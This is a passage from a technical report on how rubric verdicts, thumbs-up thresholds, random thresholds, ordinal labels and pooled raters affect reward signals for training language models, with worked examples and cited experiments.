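| Item response estimate | −1.54 | −0.01 | 0.31 | 1.24 |

The simple count rewards C as much as D, although only D includes the warning. The item response estimates are close to the true utilities only because we chose suitable parameters for the example.

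Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide how much a criterion matters. Suppose seven of eight responses meet four criteria and one meets five. The one that meets five gets an advantage of 2.65 and the rest get −0.38, whether the extra criterion is a safety warning or a matter of formatting. The rubric's weights affect the advantages when several criteria vary within a group, but not when only one does. GRPO therefore discards some of the information that the trade-off test requires, even if the rubric contains it.

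A judge's mistake can also break a tie. Yazdani and colleagues had an AI judge give three verdicts on each criterion, and 1.27% of individual verdicts differed from the majority. At that rate, a group of eight responses judged on ten criteria would have about one such verdict. If the responses would otherwise tie, that verdict determines the advantage of every response in the group.

Developers sometimes want to keep a doubtful score from influencing training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) replaced a response's reward with the group average when two AI judges strongly disagreed about it. This made the response's advantage zero, so its score could not push training in either direction.

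### Does the item response model improve training?

Yazdani and colleagues tested how often their model separates pairs of responses that met the same number of criteria, giving every criterion the same discrimination. With the normal curve, the model separated 83.3% of these pairs on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science dataset. With the logistic curve, it separated none, because the order then depends only on the number of criteria met. Two responses with identical verdicts always tie, which probably explains most of the ties that remained with the normal curve.

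Separating two responses is useful only if the better one scores higher. As with pairwise choices, the normal and logistic curves fit the data almost equally well. In a test of whether the model assigns higher probabilities to criteria that responses met than to those they missed, the normal curve scored 87.1% and the logistic curve 86.3%. So it seems risky to call one response better when the ranking depends on which curve the developer picked.

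Another experiment hid one verdict and predicted it from the response's other verdicts. Given one response that met a criterion and one that didn't, the item response model identified the one that met it 65.8% of the time. Using only the share of other criteria each response met worked equally well. The model did much better than that share when the test also mixed different criteria, but on such a test, knowing which criteria are hard helps even without any information about the response.

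The effect on ties was also smaller in realistic conditions, because rubrics with unequal points already break many ties. In groups of eight responses, the share of tied pairs fell from 5.8% to 3.6% on the medical dataset and from 20.6% to 19.1% on the science dataset.

Even so, training with the model sometimes gave better results. Yazdani and colleagues trained three language models on four datasets and measured the average share of criteria that their responses met:

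| Language model | Summed points | Item response model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.4% | 75.1% | +1.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 59.4% | 59.2% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% | 53.8% | +0.1 points |

For Qwen3.5-4B, the gains on the medical and science datasets were largest on criteria the model had often failed before training. All three models wrote shorter responses than they did after training on summed points. But each result comes from a single training run, so the 1.7-point gain could partly reflect variation between runs. The measure is the share of criteria met, so it can't show whether people would prefer the responses.

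The item response model can also reduce the number of requests to the judge. Yazdani and colleagues used Fisher information to pick the criteria most likely to distinguish the responses in a group, and judged only half of each rubric, which cut requests by about half. The resulting chatbot scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the summed points of every criterion, but about 1.2 points below one trained with the item response model on full rubrics. Choosing half of the criteria at random lowered the score by 1.6 points compared with the item response model on full rubrics, so selecting them by Fisher information recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

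All of this assumes that a rubric measures one shared quality, and that better responses are more likely to meet every criterion. But some rubrics contain trade-offs. If thorough answers to the burn question are usually long, then better answers are less likely to stay under 150 words. The model of Yazdani and colleagues can't represent this, because it requires every discrimination to be positive.

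The model also weights criteria by how informative they are rather than how important they are. A criterion that checks for a safety warning, if it has little to do with a response's other merits, would get a low discrimination and barely affect the estimate, however many points an expert had assigned it. On average this did no visible harm for Qwen3.5-4B, whose score rose by 1.7 points even when the evaluation weighted criteria by their original points. But an average can rise even if one rare and important criterion is neglected.

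### Separate verdicts or one overall rating?

A judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall rating, which leaves the weighting to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues compared this method with separate verdicts on each criterion and with a rating from 1 to 10 given without a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of feedback, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Models trained on an overall rating made with the rubric in view did best. In relative terms, they scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than models trained on ratings made without a rubric. Models trained on the weighted sum of separate verdicts did slightly worse overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe the sum's fixed weights as potentially brittle, though easier to interpret.

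A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts helps explain where the gains came from:

| Feedback during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Overall rating, with an AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Overall rating, with an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Overall rating, with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

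Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it an AI-written rubric produced without a reference answer. A rubric may therefore help more by telling the judge what a good answer contains than by dividing the judgement into parts. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, which favors models trained with them. Multiple-choice questions don't give them this advantage, and the gain there was smaller.

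The range of criteria seemed to matter more than their weights. Training on only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for full rubrics. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional gave 38.8%, so the labels did not help. A single fixed list of general criteria, such as being correct and concise, worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

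An overall rating leaves more to the judge, so the choice of judge matters more. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with the same rubrics, using overall ratings from five different AI judges. HealthBench scores ranged from 29.6% to 33.9%, compared with 25.7% before training. Several judges also encouraged long answers. With one judge, 97% of the trained model's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with about 4% before training.

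Separate verdicts don't always match people's judgments better either. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' and experts' scores for how well responses followed instructions. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put responses in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

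| How the judge scored | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Yes/no questions, asked separately | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes/no questions, asked together | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Huynh and colleagues suggest that the share of "yes" answers does worse because it ignores how much each criterion matters. That can't be the main reason for the lowest scores, because asking the questions separately greatly improved agreement without changing any weights. When the judges answered all the questions together, they tended to say "yes" to everything. Such answers are highly correlated, so a long checklist may provide little more information than a single question.

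### Do yes/no criteria make judges agree?

People may agree more about narrow questions than about overall quality. Chen and colleagues report that Mallinar and colleagues significantly improved agreement between raters by using yes/no rubrics. This is plausible because two raters who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree that it mentions a drug's side effects.

But a yes/no criterion still has a threshold, and judges can place it differently. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts in which physicians decided whether a response met one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did so at random would disagree more often, about 35% of the time.

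Neither strict physicians nor badly written criteria explain most of this. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, but for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most disagreement depended on the particular case. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad responses and to split on borderline ones, as they would if each compared an uncertain impression with a threshold. (Part of this pattern is automatic, since Borgohain and Mariathas used the physicians' own verdicts to measure quality.)

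Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Adding the missing details to test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement more than rewording the criteria, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

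A judge's probabilities can separate two answers that would both get a "yes", and they are also useful for whole rubrics. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added up the judge's estimated probabilities that a response met each criterion, weighted by importance. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe another alternative to yes/no verdicts, in which each criterion has several levels, each with a written description.

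In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, a chatbot trained with a small judge that gave probabilities reached a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for one trained with a larger judge that gave yes/no verdicts. The probabilities may not explain the whole difference, because the small judge had also been trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and the larger one had not.

### Qualities that no criterion names

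Choosing criteria for agreement can make a rubric worse at measuring quality. Judges agree almost perfectly about whether an answer is under 150 words, but length is a poor guide to quality. When people checked GPT-4o's verdicts for Xie and colleagues, 90.9% of their judgements matched the model's after weighting by importance. The disagreements were mostly about completeness, specificity and clarity. A developer who keeps only the criteria that judges agree on would tend to remove the ones that measure these qualities.

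A checklist also misses anything its author did not think to include. Suppose two answers to the burn question meet all five criteria, but one is calm and the other needlessly frightens the reader. Both answers get the same verdicts, so no weights or item response model can separate them, and more judges would only confirm those verdicts. An overall rating lets the judge consider tone, but it also reflects the judge's biases.

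In Huynh and colleagues' data, the same group of experts rated responses overall and answered yes/no questions about them. The two sets of scores had a Kendall's tau of only 0.534, which gives a rough idea of how far a checklist can depart from an overall impression. Random error and equal weighting of the questions probably explain part of the difference, and missing criteria may explain the rest.

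Developers can look for missing criteria by asking people to choose between responses that received the same verdict on every criterion. If the choices split evenly, people may see no difference, or they may have opposing tastes. If most people prefer the same response, the rubric is missing something they value.

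## When does randomization recover distinctions that a coarse format hides?

Developers can recover differences hidden by a thumbs-up threshold if they move that threshold at random, but more verdicts can't reveal a quality that a checklist leaves out.

In the burn example, responses B and C have utilities of 0.62 and 0.71. The consistent judge gives a thumbs-up at 0.5 or above, so both always pass. Suppose the developer instead sets the threshold, drawing a new one for each question uniformly at random between 0 and 1. B passes whenever the threshold is at or below 0.62, which happens 62% of the time, and C passes 71% of the time. Each answer is still only yes or no, but the approval rates now equal the utilities.

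Engineers call this technique dither. They add random variation before quantization so that the average of many coarse answers tracks the underlying value. Raising the bar by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering the judge's impression by 0.1, so a random bar works like random noise in the impression. (A judge who wavers supplies some of this noise herself, which is why repeated pairwise choices can reveal the size of a preference.)

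### Why the average is right, and what it costs

Let the bar be uniform between $a$ and $b$, and let the utility $u$ lie in that range. The chance of a yes is the share of the range below $u$:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{u-a}{b-a}.$$

If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers is yes, we can estimate the utility as

$$\hat u = a + (b-a)\,\hat p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat u] = u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat u) = \frac{(u-a)(b-u)}{n}.$$

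The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average is exactly $u$. Its variance depends on the width of the range. For bars between 0 and 1, the variances for B and C are 0.236/n and 0.206/n. The gap of 0.09 equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 220. Bars between 0.5 and 0.9 cut that number to about 36:

| Range of bars | Approval rate of B | Approval rate of C | Answers needed per response |
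|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 62% | 71% | about 220 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30% | 52.5% | about 36 |

A developer can further reduce the number of answers needed by showing the judge the same bar for both responses. Her two answers then differ only when the bar falls between 0.62 and 0.71, and about 40 bars between 0 and 1 are enough for the same confidence.

Recording each bar with its answer also helps. If this judge says yes to C and no to B at a bar of 0.65, C ranks above B. There is a 95% chance that at least one of 32 random bars falls between the two. The developer could use fewer bars by choosing each one based on the previous answers. At 0.5 both responses pass, at 0.75 both fail, and at 0.625 only C passes, so three bars separate them. Random bars therefore use more questions than necessary for one consistent judge who will answer many. They are more useful when each person answers only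 once, or when people value a response differently and the developer wants the average.

For a wavering judge, random bars reduce precision near the fixed threshold and increase it far from the threshold. Suppose her impressions have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the bars run from 0 to 1.3 so that they cover even her highest impressions. It then takes about 42 answers about B, or 33 about the excellent response D, to match the information in one exact score. With the fixed threshold of 0.5, if we know the size of her noise, it takes fewer than 3 answers about B, because her own noise is enough to dither a response near the threshold. It takes about 13,000 about D, which is so far above the threshold that her noise almost never changes her answer.

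### Random rounding on a longer scale

The same method works with more than two levels. Chaudhuri, Guo and Rabbat (2022), in *Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Data Analysis*, use it to compress the data that users' devices send to a central server. A value between two levels is rounded up with a probability equal to how far it lies from the lower level, as a fraction of the gap, and is otherwise rounded down. With levels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, B's 0.62 becomes 0.75 with 48% probability and 0.5 otherwise, which averages to 0.62.

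If the levels are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the variance of one answer is at most $\Delta^2/4$. This bound is 0.25 for two levels and about 0.016 for five. With five levels, about 12 answers per response would separate B from C, compared with 220 yes/no answers.

People can't easily round their own opinions with the right probabilities, so surveys usually randomize the question instead. A program can round this way, but if nothing limits the length of its answer, it might as well report the exact number.

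### What can go wrong

The method has three requirements. The bars must cover the whole range of people's values, the analyst must know how often each bar appears, and people must answer the bar in front of them. The table shows what an analyst would conclude about the four burn responses after any number of answers if one requirement fails:

| Situation | A (0.30) | B (0.62) | C (0.71) | D (0.95) |
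|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works, with bars from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Bars run only from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Low bars are more common than the analyst thinks | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| People move only halfway from their usual bar of 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| One person in five says yes to every bar | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The narrow range that was efficient for B and C gives wrong values for A and D, because A fails every bar and D passes every bar, so their estimates stop at the ends of the range. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a similar error in methods that add noise and then cut off values outside the permitted range. If everyone's true value is at the bottom of the range, then after the cutoff, noise can only raise the values, and the average stays too high no matter how many users there are.

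A range can also be too narrow even when the average lies well inside it. Suppose half of the people value a response at 0.30 and the other half value it at 0.94, for an average of 0.62. With bars from 0.5 to 0.9, the first group always says no and the second always says yes. The estimate is then 0.70, clearly above the estimate for B, although people value the two responses equally on average.

In the third row, each bar is the square of a uniform random number, which makes low bars more common. The responses keep their order, but the gaps between them change. The analyst could correct the gaps by squaring the approval rates, but only after learning how the software chose the bars.

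The last two errors come from the people answering, so checking the software would not reveal them. If people adjust too little to the bar in the question, differences near their usual threshold look larger than they are. People who always say yes shrink every gap by the same proportion, which is harmless on a single prompt. But if such people are more common on some prompts, the signal can fail the trade-off test.

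People's own thresholds also act as random bars. Suppose these thresholds are unrelated to the responses and normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A then gets a thumbs-up from 9% of people, B from 79%, C from 92% and D from 99.9%. These percentages put the responses in the right order, which a single shared threshold could not have done. But the gap between B and C is 13 percentage points and the gap between C and D is only 8, although the true gap between C and D is more than twice as large as the one between B and C. We can't correct this distortion without knowing how the thresholds are distributed.

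A randomly chosen rival response also acts as a random bar. A consistent judge prefers B to a rival if B's utility is higher, so B's win rate is the share of rivals with lower utility, which measures B's rank among them. If many rivals have utilities between B's 0.62 and C's 0.71, C will win far more often than B despite the modest gap in utility.

A rival has the practical advantage that people can see it. A bar of 0.68 means nothing to an annotator, so a developer has to express it as something they can use, such as an example response, a number of points or a price.

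### Randomly assigned prices

Economists use random prices to measure the value of things that nobody sells. In one kind of survey, respondents say whether they would vote for a referendum to provide a public good, such as protection for an endangered species, at a cost the researchers choose for each person. Lewbel, McFadden and Linton (2011), in *Estimating features of a distribution from binomial data*, use such answers to estimate features of the distribution of people's valuations, accounting for respondents' characteristics. An earlier version by Lewbel, Linton and McFadden (2001) lists these features as moments, such as the mean and variance, and quantiles, such as the median.

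A simple case shows how a single yes or no from each person can reveal so much. Let $W$ be the most a person would pay, and let the price $V$ be uniform between 0 and a maximum $M$ that nobody would exceed. Write $Y = 1$ for a yes and $Y = 0$ for a no. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[W] = M\,\mathbb{E}[Y], \qquad \mathbb{E}[W^2] = 2M\,\mathbb{E}[V\,Y].$$

The first formula gives the average value, and the two together give the variance. The share of people who say yes at a given price estimates the share who value the good at that price or more, and these estimates give the quantiles.

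Asking people whether they would pay a randomly chosen price can show how much they disagree, which an even split at a fixed thumbs-up threshold can't. Suppose everyone would pay \$5 for one chatbot improvement, while half would pay \$1 and half \$9 for another. If prices are drawn evenly from \$0 to \$10, both improvements get a yes half of the time. But everyone says yes to the first at \$3 and nobody does at \$7, while half say yes to the second at either price.

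Rare, very high values are much harder to measure. Suppose 99% of people would pay \$5 for a correction, and 1%, for whom the error is dangerous, would pay \$1,005. The average is \$15. A survey with prices up to \$10 would estimate it at \$5.05, because people who would pay \$1,005 give the same answers as people who would pay \$10. Raising the maximum price to \$1,005 removes the bias, but if all prices are equally likely, it takes about 15,000 answers to reduce the standard error to \$1.

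### Random thresholds in voting

Some cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget. *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, by Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues, compares several ballots for these votes and introduces one with a threshold. Voters imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects and select every project that would receive at least, say, 100.

They judged each ballot by its distortion, which in voting theory is the worst-case ratio of the best outcome's total utility to that of the outcome the votes produce. A value of 1 is perfect. Earlier sections used "distortion" more broadly, for skewed labels. With $m$ projects, choosing one at random without any votes has a distortion of at most $m$. Asking voters for their favorite affordable set of projects does no better as $m$ grows. Rankings reduce the distortion to roughly $\sqrt m$, and threshold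 ballots reduce it to roughly $\log m$.

The result depends on how thresholds are assigned to voters. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) studies thresholds that are fixed in advance and the same for everyone. *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* (Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh, 2018) gives each voter a separate random threshold between 0 and 1.

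| Threshold | Worst-case distortion with $m$ options |
|---|---|
| One fixed threshold for everyone | grows like $m$, or like $\sqrt m$ if the choice of winner is partly random |
| One random threshold for everyone | roughly $\log m$ |
| A separate random threshold for each voter | close to 1 with enough voters |

Each ballot collects the same amount of information whether voters share a threshold or have separate ones. If everyone sees the same threshold, a difference that it hides from one voter may be hidden from all of them, and adding voters doesn't reveal it. If a separate threshold is drawn at random for each voter, each option's approval rate is an unbiased estimate of its average utility, and the error shrinks as the number of voters grows.

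Developers can also use several fixed thresholds, which turns a yes/no question into a rating scale. Latifian and colleagues space them by equal ratios, for example at 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27. They prove that a rule without randomness then has distortion of at most $2(2m)^{1/t}$ with $t$ thresholds and $m$ candidates. With 100 candidates, this limit falls from 400 for one threshold to 5.8 for five. A number of thresholds proportional to $\log m$ keeps the distortion below a constant, so a finer scale can achieve much of what random thresholds do.

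"Enough voters" can be a very large number. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that with $n$ voters, the total utility of the chosen set falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction

$$\delta = m^2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2mn)}{n}},$$

with a probability of at least $1-1/n$. For four options, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 10% takes about 800,000 voters. This covers the worst case, so ordinary elections should need far fewer. They also describe a version in which each voter answers a single yes/no question about one option and one threshold. It too approaches the best outcome as the number of voters grows.

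A voter who wants a project to win can manipulate these ballots by approving it at every threshold, which produces the same error that people who always say yes produce. Paid annotators may have less reason to do this than voters, or than users who want to change a product.

The randomness can also come from the voter. In *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) let each voter name one option at random, choosing each option with probability equal to its utility for that voter. Suppose 51 people value option X at 0.51 and option Y at 0.49, while 49 people value X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone names their favorite, X wins by 51 votes to 49. With random votes, the average vote counts equal the options' total utilities, about 26 for X and 74 for Y.

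For ballots that name one option, Caragiannis and Procaccia prove that under any fixed way of turning utilities into votes, distortion grows at least like $m^2$. The random method keeps distortion below a constant once the number of voters exceeds roughly $m\log m$. They had in mind cooperative robots, such as Mars rovers that can send little data, and software can follow the random method more easily than people can. All of these results assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, which determines how one person's preferences compare with another's.

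### Unbiased labels for reward models

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* applies random rounding to graded comparisons. Let $z$ be the share of the population that prefers the first of two responses. An annotator's label $Z$ is a number from a fixed set, such as 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better". The key assumption is that the labels average out to the population's preference:

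$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = z.$$

The paper proves that such labels exist whenever the set includes values on both sides of $z$. If $z$ lies between two permitted labels $z_j$ and $z_k$, an annotator can use them with probabilities

$$P(Z=z_k) = \frac{z-z_j}{z_k-z_j}, \qquad P(Z=z_j) = \frac{z_k-z}{z_k-z_j}.$$

This is the rounding rule of Chaudhuri and colleagues, except that the two labels need not be adjacent. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the labels have the correct average of 0.8 whether they are 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, or 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. By the theorem, every unbiased way of labeling is a mixture of such two-label rules.

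The training loss is linear in the label, so all unbiased formats have the same expected loss and, with unlimited data, would lead to the same reward model. Coarse labels only add variance. For a preference of 80%, that variance is 0.16 with labels of 0 and 1, and 0.06 with labels of 0.5 and 1. The paper proves that unbiased finer labels never do worse than binary ones on a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise.

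It tested this in 2024 on two small language models. A larger reward model, Skywork, scored both responses in each pair, and a formula converted the difference in scores into a probability. The researchers trained on these probabilities directly or first rounded them at random, always to one of the two nearest labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, whose data did not come from the training set, averaged over five runs:

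| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third level. On new pairs from the training dataset, the formats differed by less than one percentage point. The gain also depended on the loss. With a hinge loss, which penalizes a pair only until the reward gap reaches a set size, exact probabilities beat binary labels by 2.2 points instead of 5.3 on RewardBench for the Llama model.

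The rounding rule probably explains much of the advantage of three levels. If the first response in a pair is preferred with probability 0.65, a binary label favors the wrong response 35% of the time. With three levels, the label is "same" 70% of the time and "better" 30% of the time, but never "worse". Real annotators would behave differently, because if 35% of them prefer the second response, many of them will say so even when "same" is available. Their labels might still be unbiased, but they would have more variance than the simulated ones.

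The researchers also controlled the amount of noise in the binary labels. Skywork's original scores implied near certainty about most pairs, so they divided the score differences by 6.7, which moved the most common probabilities to between 0.6 and 0.7. They chose this divisor partly so that the preferences would resemble the mild ones in two public datasets. A smaller divisor would have made the binary labels more consistent and left less room for improvement.

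A reward model and a rounding rule generated all of the labels, so the labels were unbiased by design. The experiment therefore shows what unbiased fine labels can do, without showing that people give such labels.

The paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a definite value, but it doesn't make the answers unbiased. Suppose every annotator correctly estimates that 65% of people prefer the first response and picks the nearest label. All of them say "slightly better", so the average is 0.75 and the estimated reward gap is 1.10 instead of 0.62. Adding more annotators would not reduce this error. To be unbiased, annotators would have to say "slightly better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, and people are unlikely to do that without being told.

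### Randomizing the decision instead of the question

In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) use randomness after people have answered. They ask whether scores are any use when each rater's scale is unknown. The scale may be any rule that gives better responses higher scores, so one rater's 0.3 may mean the same as another's 0.9.

In the simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two responses, assigned at random. Picking the response with the higher score may be right only half of the time. Suppose one reviewer reports true utilities between 0 and 1, and the other adds 1 to every utility. The second reviewer's response always gets the higher score, so this rule picks the better response only when that reviewer happens to be assigned it.

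Wang and Shah prove that no other deterministic rule always beats guessing either. Any other rule must sometimes pick the response with the lower score. Suppose it does so when the first reviewer gives a 0.6 and the second gives a 0.4. The two reviewers might use identical scales, in which case the response with the 0.6 is better. The rule is then wrong whenever that response is randomly assigned to the first reviewer, so it is right at most half of the time.

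A randomized rule does always beat guessing. If the scores are $y_1$ and $y_2$, it picks the response with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1+w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } w(d)=\frac{d}{1+d}.$$

The rule works because the gap between the scores tends to be larger when the better response has the higher score. Suppose the generous reviewer adds 1. If that reviewer gets C, the scores are 1.71 and 0.62, a gap of 1.09, and the rule picks C 76.1% of the time. If that reviewer gets B, the scores are 1.62 and 0.71, a gap of 0.91, and the rule wrongly picks B 73.8% of the time. On average, the rule picks C, the better response, 51.1% of the time.

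The same calculation shows how small the advantage can be:

| Reviewers' scales | Randomized rule is right | Picking the higher score is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both report the true utility | 54.1% | 100% |
| One adds 1 | 51.1% | 50% |
| One adds 10 | 50.04% | 50% |

The advantage is always positive, but it can be very close to zero, depending on the scales. In the first row, where the reviewers share a scale, the randomized rule gives up most of the available accuracy in exchange for this guarantee. Wang and Shah found the same trade-off when they simulated many pairs of items. Their rule made roughly a quarter fewer errors than guessing when both reviewers were accurate, and about 9% fewer when one of them added 1.

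For any number of reviewers who each score one of two items, Wang and Shah construct scales for which the usual rules, comparing the means or the medians, are no better than guessing. To make the mean fail, they add so much to one reviewer's scores that the addition outweighs all the other scores. Applying the randomized rule to separate pairs of reviewers and taking a majority vote still beats guessing. Wang and Shah also prove that when each reviewer scores two items from a longer list, a method based on their rule recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only the order of each reviewer's scores. The proof assumes that all true rankings are equally likely beforehand.

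With ordinary biases, however, comparing mean scores requires far fewer pairs of reviewers than the randomized rule. Suppose every pair has one accurate reviewer and one who adds 1, and they are randomly assigned to score B or C. Comparing the means then picks C about 98% of the time with roughly 500 pairs, while a majority vote of the randomized rule needs about 7,900 pairs to match that accuracy.

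The idea is close to Thomas Cover's solution to a puzzle about two envelopes. Each envelope contains a number, and a player sees one at random and has to guess whether it is the larger. Cover's player draws a random threshold and guesses "larger" if the visible number is above it. If the threshold falls between the two numbers, the guess is always right, and otherwise it is right half the time. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71 and the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the player wins 54.5% of the time.

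This random bar differs from the one in a dithered question, where each new bar gets a new answer from a person. Here the player draws the bar after seeing the number, so repeating the draw adds no information. If a developer applied Wang and Shah's rule to the same two scores a thousand times and took the majority, the result would almost always be the response with the higher score. The deterministic rule makes the same choice, and that rule can fail.

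## When does pooling many raters recover finer preferences, and when does it distort them?

Averaging many raters' judgments makes a feedback signal finer if the raters are judging the same quantity and their errors are independent. If they want different things, the average can favor a response that people value less overall, and adding raters makes that result look more certain without correcting it.

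### Independent errors

Suppose $n$ raters score the same response, and each rater's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of raters halves it. In the burn example, with an error of 0.1 per judge, the gap of 0.09 between B and C equals two standard errors when each response has about 10 exact scores.

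Coarse ratings can do nearly as well. Suppose many judges use the five-point scale with thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

| Response | Latent utility | Average if judges make no errors | Average if each judge has an independent error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 2 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.62 | 4 | 3.60 |
| C | 0.71 | 4 | 4.05 |
| D | 0.95 | 5 | 4.93 |

No single judge can give a score of 3.60, but the average can reach it because the judges' errors act as dither. About 13 ratings per response distinguish B from C as reliably as 10 exact scores. One point on this scale covers 0.2 units of utility, so B and C should differ by 0.45 points, and their averages do. D's average should be 1.2 points above C's but is only about 0.9 above it, because judges can't give more than a 5.

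Varied thresholds can have the same effect, but if judges make no errors and share the same thresholds, they all give B and C a 4, no matter how many judges there are.

Pooling also raises reliability. If one rater's reliability is $\rho$, the average of $n$ raters has a reliability of $n\rho/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. A single judge who scored only B and C had a reliability of 0.17, so the average of 20 such judges would have a reliability of 0.80.

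### Errors that raters share

Now suppose that a share $c$ of the error variance is common to all raters, perhaps because they all overrate confident answers. The variance of the average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right).$$

| Raters | Error of the average, all errors independent | Error of the average, 20% of variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
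| 25 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.045 |

With 20% of the variance shared, no number of raters can do better than five fully independent ones.

Biases particular to one rater are easier to remove. Nordio and colleagues modeled each worker's score as including independent noise and a constant personal bias. If each worker scores several items, a program can estimate these biases and subtract them, and in simulations accurate estimates limited the harm the biases caused. But the model assumes that a worker's bias is the same for every item. A preference for long answers raises some scores more than others, so if most workers share it, the correction would leave it in the pooled scores as apparent quality.

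Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add context to posts, also corrects for differences of viewpoint. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes its model. In slightly simplified notation, rater $i$'s rating of note $j$ is

$$\mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + p_i q_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $\alpha_i$ is the rater's leniency, $\beta_j$ is the note's quality, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The product $p_i q_j$ is positive when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. Suppose 70% of raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 30% have −1. Ignoring the constant and leniency, a note with a quality of 0.2 and a slant of 0.6 gets an average rating of 0.44, while a neutral note with a quality of 0.3 gets 0.30. A plain average therefore ranks the slanted note higher, whereas the model ranks the neutral note higher because it separates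 quality from slant.

Removing the viewpoint term probably improves fact-checking, where raters' agreement with their own side is a likely source of error. For a chatbot's tone or level of detail, the term may reflect what people want, so removing it could discard real preferences.

### Why averages of ordinal ratings can reverse

Stevens' warning about unequal steps also applies to averages over many raters. Suppose thousands of people rate two chatbots:

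| Chatbot | Poor | Good | Excellent | Average with labels 1, 2, 3 | Average with labels 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| Y | 10% | 75% | 15% | 2.05 | 2.95 |

X wins if the step from "poor" to "good" is equal to the step from "good" to "excellent", but Y wins if the first step is more than 1.5 times as large as the second. More ratings make the percentages more precise but don't show how large the steps are.

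The reversal is possible because X has more ratings than Y at both ends of the scale. If X had more "excellent" ratings and no more "poor" ones, it would rank above Y with any labels that keep the order.

Economists have debated this problem in happiness surveys. Bond and Lang (2019) point out in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that ranking two groups' average happiness without further assumptions requires strong conditions that are unlikely ever to hold. Even if happiness is normally distributed within each group, as researchers often assume, the ranking is safe only if the groups have exactly equal variances.

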